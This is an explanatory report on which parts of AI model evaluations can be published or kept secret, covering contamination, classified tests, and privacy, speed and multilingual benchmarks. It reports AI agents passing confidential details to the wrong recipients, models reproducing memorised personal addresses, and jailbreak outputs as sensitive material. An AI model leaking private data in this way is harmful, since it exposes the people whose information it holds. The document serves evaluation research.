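# Public and confidential evaluation of general-purpose AI models, and which tests must stay secret

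## What makes a test of an AI model public or confidential?

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task, including drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. An evaluation is any organised test of what such a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its code, so developers, customers and governments rely heavily on evaluations. This is especially true for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Some evaluators publish nearly everything about their tests, some publish almost nothing, and many fall in between.

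Developers test their own models and describe some of the results in a model report (or "system card"), usually published with the model. Independent evaluators include Scale AI, a company that sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. University groups also run tests, such as Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Government evaluators include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that became CAISSI in autumn 2026. By May 2026 CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also give CAISI versions with weakened guardrails. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, also takes part in testing. These bodies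 have different interests, and in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks every evaluator to declare any conflict of interest, including ties to the developer.

### From questions to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. (Usage varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, has "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and a footnote that others call this a benchmark.)

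The evaluator sends the model one question at a time, records each output and applies a rule to compare it with the answer key. For a multiple-choice question, this means checking a letter. For an open-ended question, a human expert or a second AI model marks the answer against a written rubric. A formula then combines the marks into a single score, often the percentage of correct answers. The score also depends on many settings, including the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is. Two honest evaluators can therefore get different scores from the same model on the same questions.

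There is also luck. Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The interesting thing is how it would do on other questions of the same kind, and 100 questions only give an estimate of that. A confidence interval is a range around the score that expresses this uncertainty. In ISED's example, 83 correct answers out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%. The "95%" describes the method: if evaluators kept drawing fresh sets of 100 similar questions and computing the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the model's true success rate. The numbers match the Wilson formula, which for a share *p* of correct answers out of *n* gives the two ends of the range as

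$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. A rival model with 87 correct answers gets a range of about 79% to 92%, so its four-point lead may well be chance. With 1,000 questions and the same 83%, the range shrinks to about 81% to 85%. (Finer methods exist. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, tried one on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely.)

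Readers can do this arithmetic without seeing the questions. They can work out a basic range if the evaluator publishes the number of questions along with the score, but not from "83%" alone.

### Eight separate choices

An evaluator can decide separately whether to disclose or withhold each of at least eight things about a test, although people often talk as if the whole test were either public or secret.

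1. The existence of the test. An evaluator can test a model without telling anyone, or can announce a programme and keep quiet about who takes part. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's role in a voluntary testing programme but did not name the companies in it, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.
2. The design: what the test should measure, how its makers built and ran it, and the evidence that it measures that thing. Small details count here. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, ask developers to give the number of questions, the exact model version and the safeguards active during testing. Without the last of these, a reader cannot tell an incapable model from one that refused to answer.
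3. The questions. An evaluator can publish all of them, a portion, or a single example. Even the single example is often hard to find: *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and found examples of test material among the weaker points of all three.
4. The answer key, along with marking notes and rubrics. Organisers of research competitions often keep the answers back even when contestants know the task and its format well in advance.
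5. The model's outputs. These can give away the questions, and in a dangerous subject a good answer does more harm than the question did.
6. The scores, either as one overall figure or broken down by topic.
7. The pass threshold, meaning the result that would count as a pass or as cause for alarm. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability. A score without a threshold shows how a model compares with others but not whether anyone should worry.
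8. The decision that follows, for example to release the model, delay it or add safeguards. This too can stay hidden. The Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models under a review more thorough than the public knew, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues use a simpler division, between a benchmark's content and its design, which covers the middle of this list. Content is the questions, answer keys and scoring materials, and design is the second item above. They take the SAT, the American college admission test, as a precedent. The College Board keeps its active questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Critics can therefore argue in detail about whether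 the SAT is fair without seeing the active questions.

The scoring rule is hard to classify as either design or content. Truong and colleagues first count the matching rule and the combining formula as content, which they want hidden, but later list "scoring criteria" among the things a transparent design should reveal. ISED wants evaluators to make the calculation clear, down to the code or the instructions for an AI judge, because a score means little without it. But developers can optimise for a formula they know. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, has a public and fixed ranking formula, and Truong and colleagues argue that this encourages developers to optimise for the Arena instead of for general quality. One workable approach is to treat the general scoring method as design and the marking notes for particular questions as content.

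### Three tests on the list

HELM is close to fully open. Its 42 scenarios and seven metrics have public documentation, and Stanford also releases the prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring scripts.

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of 1,865 programming tasks, has three parts that differ in how much is public. Anyone can see the 731 public tasks. Another 276 come from the proprietary code of 18 startups. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, keeps that code private but publishes the scores on a separate leaderboard. It holds back the remaining 858 tasks for future analysis and leaves their scores off its public leaderboards. Both closed parts are private test sets, which means that their content is withheld from developers and the public, whether or not the scores are published.

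A test is classified if the law restricts its content, method or results to people with government clearance. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified test of models' hacking abilities in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order is public, so the test's existence is not secret. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the test's threshold and become "covered frontier models".

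| | HELM | SWE-Bench Pro, startup code | US classified cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Public | Public | Public |
| Design | Public | Public in outline | Classified, apart from the subject |
| Questions | Public, except some medical items | Private | Classified |
| Answer key | Public in general | Private, like the code | Classified |
| Outputs | Public in general | Would expose parts of the code | Part of the classified process |
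| Scores | Public | Public | Go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Threshold | None; compares models | None; compares models | Classified |
| Decision | None attached | None attached | Designation by the NSA director, with no duty to publish it |

Some government tests are less confidential than the last column suggests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that began in summer 2026, runs models on data their developers have never seen. NIST publishes each task's specification and the results, but protects submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive material that is not classified. In terms of the list, AITE is much closer to the startup part of SWE-Bench Pro than to the NSA's test.

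The word "withheld" also doesn't specify from whom. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted parties such as governments and oversight bodies, and the model's developer, who may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator may reasonably send a full transcript to the developer, a summary to a government institute, and only a score to everyone else.

### Four reasons for withholding

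Four reasons explain most of the secrecy. There are others, such as protecting patients, which is why HELM withholds some medical items. The four main reasons justify hiding different things for different lengths of time.

One reason to keep a test confidential is to keep its scores valid. Contamination, the presence of test content or close copies of it in a model's training data, can inflate scores because the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Whether private questions prevent this in practice is an empirical question. This reason can justify withholding the questions, the answer key and any outputs that reveal them. It does not justify hiding what the test measures, and it seldom justifies hiding the scores.

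Confidentiality can also be temporary. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a sealed exam in which developers commit to a final version of their model before anyone outside the organising committee sees the tasks, and the organisers release the tasks and scoring code after marking. That works for a one-off event, but an evaluator who wants to reuse the questions next year has to keep them private for longer. ISED thinks a large proportion must stay private because developers can use even a released portion to generate similar training material, though how large a proportion is unsettled.

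Another reason to keep a test confidential is to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may need an answer key with real detail about building weapons. Records of successful "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, can also contain dangerous information. In these cases the outputs are as sensitive as the questions, and occasionally the model's name is too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a proposal from an association of leading developers, lists "models tested" among the things to publish, but makes an exception where the results show that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. The evaluator therefore cannot always decide what to publish before seeing the results.

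How long this secrecy should last depends on the kind of danger. The Forum suggests sharing details of a weakness in a particular model more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. There is no obvious date for sharing instructions on making a pathogen, because no developer can fix the danger they pose.

A state secret may reveal only what a government knows or can do, and need not be dangerous in a stranger's hands. It is easy to confuse with dangerous knowledge because officials defend both in the name of national security. If the NSA tests a model against its own code-breaking methods, publishing the test would expose those methods, and VandeHei notes that some of the agency's best tools have long been highly classified. This reason for secrecy can apply to every item on the list, from the questions to the threshold and the decision. It also has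 no natural end, and the June order sets no date for lifting the secrecy. The think tank IAPS pointed out that the order also leaves open which factors determine the threshold and how much the public will learn about them.

The remaining reason for confidentiality is commercial property. Some of the code in SWE-Bench Pro is private because the 18 startups own it and a competitor would gain from reading it. Scale Labs can publish the scores because they reveal very little of that code. Developers also have secrets, such as their training data. This kind of protection lasts as long as the owner keeps the material secret or a contract requires secrecy.

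The law sometimes groups these reasons together. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety documents but lets them black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Martinez (2025) says this permission applies only to published documents, and warns that developers may also have signed confidentiality agreements with the suppliers who helped them build or test a model.

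A test can be confidential for several reasons at once. For example, an evaluator might build hacking exercises from a client's own software, which still has unfixed security flaws. The evaluator might keep the exercises private to prevent contamination and avoid helping attackers, and also because the client owns the code. Contamination stops mattering when the evaluator retires the exercises, and the security risk largely ends when the client fixes the software, but the client still owns the code.

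## Why publish tests of privacy, speed and language ability?

The case for secrecy is weak for many ordinary tests. A measurement of how quickly a model answers has no answer key to protect, and an attacker learns nothing useful from a test of a model's Icelandic. Privacy tests need more care, because the record of a successful leak may contain somebody's real address. But people choosing a model need to know about its privacy, speed and language ability, and evaluators can publish most of what they find.

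### Privacy is three separate problems

A model may reproduce personal details it memorised from its training data. It may also pass on information somebody gave it in confidence, for example by copying a private note into a work email. The company running the model may store customers' conversations or train new models on them, but no test of the model's behaviour can detect this.

To measure memorisation, developers give the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages from its training data. A passage counts as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly, and the memorisation rate is the share of outputs that match. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes a test of this kind on over 700,000 training documents. Google also checked the memorised passages with a tool that flags possible personal information, and it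 flagged none. *VaultGemma* (2025), also from Google, covers a model trained with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can influence the finished model. Google detected no memorisation in about a million samples, but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

Outsiders can rarely repeat such tests, because most developers keep their training data secret. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, had to use three models whose training data is public. They wanted to know how much a model reproduces when nobody is trying to extract anything. They measured the amount of copied text under attack, *f*<sub>c</sub>, by feeding the model the opening of a training document, and the amount in non-adversarial use, *f*<sub>p</sub>, by feeding it an unrelated sentence,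 one common word or nothing at all. Their propensity score is

$$\frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}$$

so 0.5 means that the model copies equally in both situations. With ordinary sentences as prompts the models copied far less, and one measure of near-verbatim copying was 4 to 57 times higher under attack. With no prompt, or a single word, they copied about as much as under attack, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and training data. Most of that text was harmless boilerplate such as software licences.

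Even when a model's training data is secret, an evaluator can test for privacy leaks by asking for facts that are almost certainly in it. A federal regulator made the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company, public years ago. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked three models for the addresses of 200 people in that archive. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three, gave the exact address for 15.5% of them. After extra training on trivia questions that contained no personal information, the figure rose to 37.0%, while the model's refusal rate did not change. A privacy score therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested, since further training can make it out of date even when the new material is unrelated.

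These numbers are easy to get wrong, because a model can often guess an email address from a name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested for this in 32 languages. For each item, they measured the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the target, as a share of the target's length. Their largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses correctly, but in those cases the prompt already contained about 90% of the address on average. When they counted only prompts with little overlap, successes fell to nearly zero.

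Luo and colleagues used fairly old models, so their result does not rule out memorisation in newer ones. Zhang and Mireshghallah excluded every email address that followed a standard pattern, such as first name, dot, surname, and added 100 fictional employees as a control. The models never produced a fictional employee's address, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had memorised the real addresses it recalled.

### Telling the wrong person

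Leaks during a task need a different kind of test, because whether a fact is fine to share can depend on who receives it. A doctor can send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Researchers call this contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term, and a test based on it has to specify who may know what.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act in other programs. Its 936 tasks involve invented people and working copies of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send an update about a job candidate. While gathering material, the agent finds a confidential background check and includes it in the message to the hiring manager, though nobody asked for it. The leakage rate is the share of tasks in which at least one protected fact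 reaches someone who should not have it.

The rates ran from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so the leaky ones were perfectly competent at the work itself. Some other patterns matter to a buyer:

- The surrounding software makes a difference. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when Guo and colleagues ran it in OpenClaw, an alternative agent program.
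- Agents guard obvious secrets much better than everyday details. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 84.7% of personal preferences.
- One clean run is weak evidence. Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

None of these figures measures how often agents leak in everyday use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a separate agent had already leaked. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, also searched for scenarios likely to cause problems, and they ask readers to treat their percentages as a ranking. Twelve of their 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it was supposed to share in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%.

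They also divide the leakage rate by the share of scenarios the agent attempted, because an agent could otherwise score well by refusing to do anything. One agent leaked in 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9%, so its adjusted rate is 18.8 / 58.1, or 32.4%.

A third benchmark, *CI-Work* (2026), simulates office work and reports violation rates between 15.80% and 50.87%. The benchmarks use different tasks, models and definitions of a violation, so results can be compared only within each one, and these rates don't show that office agents are safer.

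### What only an audit can check

Chatbots increasingly store notes about their users, and these notes can leak too. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Gemini sent emails containing details from its stored memories that the user had not mentioned in that conversation. Over repeated trials, it disclosed 71% of the tested details at least once. In a collection of ChatGPT memories described in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 28% included personal data as European law defines it, and 52% included psychological information.

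Users can see a model's memories, but not what the provider keeps on its own servers. Questioning the model won't reveal this, because it has no reliable information about its owner's storage systems. A provider could quietly save every conversation while its model earned a perfect privacy score, so somebody has to inspect the company. An auditor might plant a marked test conversation, follow it through the logs and backups, see which employees can open it, and check that the company deletes it on the promised date and never adds it to a training set. A contract that forbids training on customer data is useful, but customers need the audit to find out whether the company complies.

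Professional testers face the same problem. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) wanted providers to delete the test questions from *M-GATE*, their benchmark of language ability, or at least not train on them. Not every provider offers such terms, so the researchers sent some of their confidential questions under standard terms.

### How fast is a model?

Two numbers describe most of a model's speed. The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. Tokens per second is the rate at which the rest arrives. If the wait is *t* seconds and the rate is *r*, an answer of *n* tokens takes roughly

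$$T = t + \frac{n}{r}$$

seconds. Suppose model A starts quickly and writes slowly, and model B does the opposite:

| | Time to first token | Tokens per second | 500-token answer | 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 s | 50 | 10.5 s | 40.5 s |
| Model B | 10 s | 200 | 12.5 s | 20 s |

A is faster on the short answer and B on the long one. They tie at about 633 tokens, a little under 500 words of English. Which model is faster therefore depends on what the buyer needs it for. Someone building a telephone assistant would choose A, because ten seconds of silence is too long on the phone, while someone generating long reports overnight would choose B.

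The two numbers also depend on the conditions of the test. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything, so longer prompts mean longer waits. If a system reads 10,000 tokens a second, a 500-token question adds 0.05 seconds and a 100,000-token contract adds 10 seconds.

Many current models write out intermediate steps that the user never sees, and these can matter even more. At 200 tokens a second, 2,000 hidden tokens take ten seconds, which would account for all of model B's delay. An evaluator who measured the delay only up to the first hidden token would report that B responds almost at once, so anyone publishing a figure has to state which token they timed.

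A speed figure that leaves out the reasoning setting could be wrong for a given customer by a very large factor. Burkert and colleagues counted output tokens on a grammar test that needs only a "yes" or "no". Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about 790 times as many tokens in its default mode as it did with reasoning turned down to the minimum. The cost of the full test rose from around 23 cents to about $21, and the score rose from 0.19 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is guessing. GPT-5.5 produced about 84 times as many tokens at its high setting as it did with no reasoning.

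Tokens also differ in size because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and some cut certain scripts into tiny pieces. Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text can take about six times as many tokens under one provider's tokenizer as under another's. If models using those two tokenizers both wrote 100 tokens a second, one would take about six times as long to write the same text. Characters per second is therefore a fairer measure of speed than tokens per second for languages other than English.

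### The same model from different hosts

A model's speed depends partly on the company that runs it. When a developer releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, any firm with enough hardware can offer the model to customers, and developers of closed models often sell them through several cloud companies. These hosts use different chips and process many customers' requests together in batches. Larger batches make each answer cheaper but may make each customer wait longer. Some hosts round the weights to fewer digits to save memory and time. Customers far from the data centre also wait slightly longer because of network delay. Traffic varies over the day, so the same host may be quick at night and slow in the afternoon.

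The host can even affect the answers. Aggressive rounding of the weights can make a model less accurate. Burkert and colleagues also explain why answers can vary even at temperature 0, the least random setting, where a model always picks its highest-scoring next token. The order in which the chips add up numbers depends on the hardware and on how many requests are in the batch, and this produces tiny rounding differences. When two tokens are almost tied, these differences can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. Burkert and colleagues tested each model through a single host and named the host, so that readers know what the scores refer to.

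A useful speed report therefore names the model version, host, region, date and reasoning setting, and gives the lengths of the prompt and the answer. It should include a typical response time and a slow one, such as the time within which 95% of answers arrived, because customers notice slow answers. None of this needs to be secret, because the tester can write new prompts every day and they contain nothing for a model to memorise. The results go out of date quickly, since a host can change its hardware without telling anyone.

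### Translated tests and native ones

Most well-known benchmarks were first written in English. The cheapest way to test another language is to translate one of them, which also makes scores comparable across languages because the questions are the same. But the translated questions can still depend on knowledge of the original culture. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) discusses MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge. An earlier analysis found that 28% of MMLU's questions need culturally specific knowledge, and that 84.9% of those requiring geography are about North America or Europe. A Nepali translation of MMLU therefore partly tests how well a model can answer questions about America in Nepali.

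Alternatively, speakers of the language can write the test. Vintar and colleagues describe an Italian benchmark of 10,000 questions taken from public examinations, and a Polish one with 600 manually written questions on subjects such as history, art and grammar. Even the largest models were mediocre at the Polish grammar and vocabulary questions. Native tests like these reveal much more about a model's ability in a single language, but researchers can't use them to compare its ability across languages. If a model gets 80% on the Italian test and 70% on the Polish one, the Polish questions may be harder.

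M-GATE has one task of each kind, in 30 languages, and Burkert and colleagues ran it on 53 models. In the native task, a model has to classify sentences by whether they contain a mistake. Three professional linguists per language wrote sentences that test a point of grammar English does not have. One Finnish sentence about going to Thailand has the wrong case ending on "Thailand". A sentence qualified only if at least two of five trial models misclassified it and the other two linguists then agreed it was valid. The final set for each language has 100 sentences, half of which contain an error.

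Burkert and colleagues score this with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP is the number of errors caught, FN errors missed, TN correct sentences passed and FP correct sentences wrongly flagged, then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 78% of the errors and passed 58% of the correct sentences. On 100 sentences, half of them with errors, it would catch 39 errors, miss 11, pass 29 correct sentences and wrongly flag 21, which gives a score of (1,131 − 231) / 2,449, or about 0.37. Its published score, an average over languages, is 0.36. The median model scored −0.02.

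Low scores are expected here because the linguists picked sentences that models get wrong. On a sample of more ordinary errors, the models that Burkert and colleagues rechecked scored between 0.68 and 0.94. The hard set is good for telling strong models apart and finding blind spots, but it does not measure how well a model will proofread a normal letter.

The translation task uses the same English sentences for every language. The model translates a sentence into, say, Fijian and then back into English, and three AI judges from different companies rate how much of the meaning was preserved. The judges compare two English texts, so rating them requires no Fijian. Burkert and colleagues checked the judges against three professional linguists on 300 examples, and the two sets of average ratings had a correlation of 0.78. A known weakness of the method is that a model can make a mistake in the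 first translation and cancel it in the second.

### What an average hides

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average model scored 0.89 for Brazilian Portuguese and 0.88 for German, but 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. The scores closely follow the amount of text in each language on the web, with a correlation of 0.86 between the scores and the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

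How well a model handles a language depends more on how much people write in it online than on how many people speak it. Tagalog has around 80 million speakers and Icelandic about 370,000, yet Icelandic has almost four times Tagalog's share of Common Crawl. Maltese scores about 0.74, much better than its tiny share would predict. Burkert and colleagues suggest that this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which gives models plenty of careful translations to learn from.

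A single "multilingual score" hides all this. Suppose a model scores 0.85 in 28 languages and 0.30 in Fijian. Its average is 0.83, which gives readers no sign that the model is close to useless in Fijian. Weighting the average by number of speakers would give Fijian almost no weight. The average can also hide progress. In the ten languages least represented in training data, the typical score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across models released between May 2024 and June 2026, while the top group's rose only from 0.82 to 0.85.

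Averaging scores across tasks causes a similar problem. The GPT-5 models are among the best translators in M-GATE but weak at finding grammatical errors, and the opposite is true of Mistral's models. A publisher that needs translation would therefore want a different model from one that needs proofreading. Burkert and colleagues report the two scores separately and publish results for each language on a public site, but keep the questions private.

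### A joint test by government institutes

Government institutes have worked together to test whether models' safeguards still work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise by members of the international network of AI institutes, which covered ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. People who knew each language then decided whether the answers were acceptable.

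On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and most languages did slightly worse than English. Surprisingly, English did worse on privacy, falling about 8 percentage points behind the best other language for one model and about 14 points for the other. In a typical failure, the model gave a warning and then the forbidden advice. In the lower-resourced languages, the models sometimes lost track of the conversation completely. When a tester asked in Telugu about a man's family, the model invented a film career for him, switched to English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born.

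The exercise also exposed problems that the testers might have missed working only in English. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that one prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the models had no copyright reason to refuse. An AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, too many for the judge to be left unsupervised. Japan and Australia each reran part of the test in their own computing environment to see whether the results changed.

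The institutes published the prompts and a long report, but they call the models "Model A" and "Model B" in the results. In Kiswahili, the two differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to a Kenyan hospital, but the hospital can't use the report to make that choice.

### Who gains from publication

A good test takes a lot of work to make but almost none to share. M-GATE needed three linguists for each of 30 languages to write and check its grammar questions. Guo and colleagues collected 56,160 agent runs. To search one model's training data for copied text, Barmina and colleagues first had to spend 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours indexing it. A clinic or a school could not do any of this, and it would be wasteful for a thousand of them to try. A published table of results is close to what economists call a public good, which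 is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using. David Duvenaud of Canada's Vector Institute uses the same term in the announcement of the institute's *State of Evaluation Study* (2025), which released results and code for 11 models on 16 benchmarks.

Speakers of small languages have the most to gain from published tests, because companies have little commercial reason to test those languages. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has a widely used index of model intelligence, which combined nine benchmarks in November 2026. In the company's *AI Model Evaluations*, none of the nine is labeled "multilingual", and the only benchmark with that label is marked as a legacy test. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, has about 170,000 speakers, and no developer will lose much money by neglecting it. A public score of 0.3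 at least gives Bhutan's government something to show a developer. Similarly, Vintar and colleagues propose a shared European registry of benchmarks so that people can see which languages and skills nobody is testing.

But publication does not give these communities control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the government institutes. African researchers often supplied the data, language skills and tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computers and the rules of the test. Kenya's institute moved from marking answers in one exercise to designing tasks in a later one, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running the models. Open prompts and code would let Kenyan researchers repeat a test with their own priorities, but they would still need to pay for the computing,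 and a developer could still cut off their access to a closed model.

Outsiders can also correct a published test, as happened in the work on memorised email addresses. Luo and colleagues argued that lucky guesses had inflated earlier leak rates, which they could do because the earlier researchers had described their methods. Seven months later, Zhang and Mireshghallah discussed this criticism and had a test that addressed it. If each group had kept its method private, the inflated rates might still be in use.

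### Reusing results in government purchasing

Public agencies often need the same things from the software they buy. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, announced a partnership with CAISI. CAISI is to supply testing tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks. GSA will use them for USAi, its AI platform for federal employees, and test models on real government work. The two also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. GSA expects this to avoid duplicated effort and lower costs.

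The announcement promises shared methods. Sharing results would save agencies more work, though how much depends on the property tested. Language scores are easy to reuse. If one agency establishes that a model writes poor Tagalog, another agency that needs letters in Tagalog can rule it out. Speed results are reusable only if the second agency uses the same host and sends prompts of similar length. Privacy results are the riskiest to reuse, because Claude Opus 5 leaked private information in 32.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks with one agent program and 43.6% with another. An agency could use published scores to draw up a shortlist, then run a small test on its own documents in its own software. It would also have to audit how the provider handles data, or rely on another agency's audit of the same service under the same contract.

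### Do the objections hold up?

Published scores can mislead. "AI agent leaks secrets 94% of the time" would be a false headline about Guo and colleagues' work, as would "AI cannot do grammar" about M-GATE. The consequences can be serious. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that people now cite memorisation research in lawsuits, and that some of them claim more than the evidence can support. But in the first two cases, the researchers explained how they chose their tasks, so readers can find the correction in the same document as the number. The risk of misleading readers is a good argument against publishing a score on its own. An evaluator should put the essential warning right next to the figure ("94.4% of tasks selected because another agent leaked"), since few people who repeat a number have read the appendix.

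Developers may tune their models to public tests, and for these properties some tuning is welcome. If a developer works on Kinyarwanda to get a higher score, people in Rwanda get a better model. Goel and Gurevych tried three simple fixes on their own benchmark and cut the adjusted leakage rate by 33 to 36 percentage points, while the agents also got better at the tasks. Developers can copy those fixes. Tuning does harm when a model improves only on the test questions, or when a host gives faster service to an account it recognises as a tester's. Testers can avoid the second problem by buying access as ordinary customers. The first is a good reason to keep some questions private, as M-GATE does, but the scores can still be published.

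Running one model through M-GATE's grammar test cost between 2 cents and $240, so the large expense is in writing and checking the questions. Every buyer would prefer that someone else paid for this. Companies sometimes do for their own reasons, and readers should know that M-GATE comes from a division of RWS, a translation firm that sells data and services to AI developers. The costs also recur. The 11 models the Vector Institute tested included the best available in early 2025, and all of them have since fallen far behind. A government that wants public results for small languages will probably have to fund tests and keep funding them as new models come out, but this is still cheaper than having every ministry and hospital commission its own.

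### Publish the leak rate, withhold the prompt

Prompts that make a model recite a real person's address are a clear exception, because they will work for anyone who pastes them in. Leak rates are safe to publish because they expose nobody. Zhang and Mireshghallah reported only overall leak rates. They withheld their list of 200 names and addresses, and also the retrained models, which would have made those addresses easier to extract. They did print the wording of their questions, which seems reasonable because it is a plain request with a blank for the name, and the Enron archive is already public. Wording that drew out medical records would itself be dangerous to publish.

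In such a case, evaluators should give the full prompt only to the developer. They can publish the leak rate, the kind of information involved, the model version and the number of attempts. Tests of agents can usually avoid this problem by using invented people, as Guo and colleagues did, so that a leaked diagnosis belongs to no real person. Tests of memorised training data can't do this, because they are meant to find out whether the model contains real details. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, it can block a dangerous prompt, which may then be safe to publish. With an open-weight model, the copies that people have already downloaded will keep the memorised details, so the prompt may never be safe to publish.

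## Can outsiders use public leaderboards to check developers' claims?

A leaderboard is a published ranking of models scored under one procedure. Developers also publish scores for their own models, usually on launch day and in a chart that ranks their own model first. A customer or regulator who doubts the chart can look for the same model on a leaderboard that someone else runs.

Public leaderboards can be a good way for outsiders to check developers' claims. In 2025, outside checks showed that Meta had promoted a score from a model nobody could download, and that the version of OpenAI's o3 on sale did far worse on a hard mathematics test than the one OpenAI had demonstrated. But leaderboards also have faults. In the same year, researchers accused the most influential one of letting a few big companies test many models in private and publish only the best result.

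### What a real check needs

An outsider has to test the same model that customers get. This is hard because one product name can cover several versions, and a developer can let the same version use more or less computing per answer. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a post that compared its scores with those of other models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI kept changing the numbers after publication. One change raised the score of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol, so no customer could have reproduced it.

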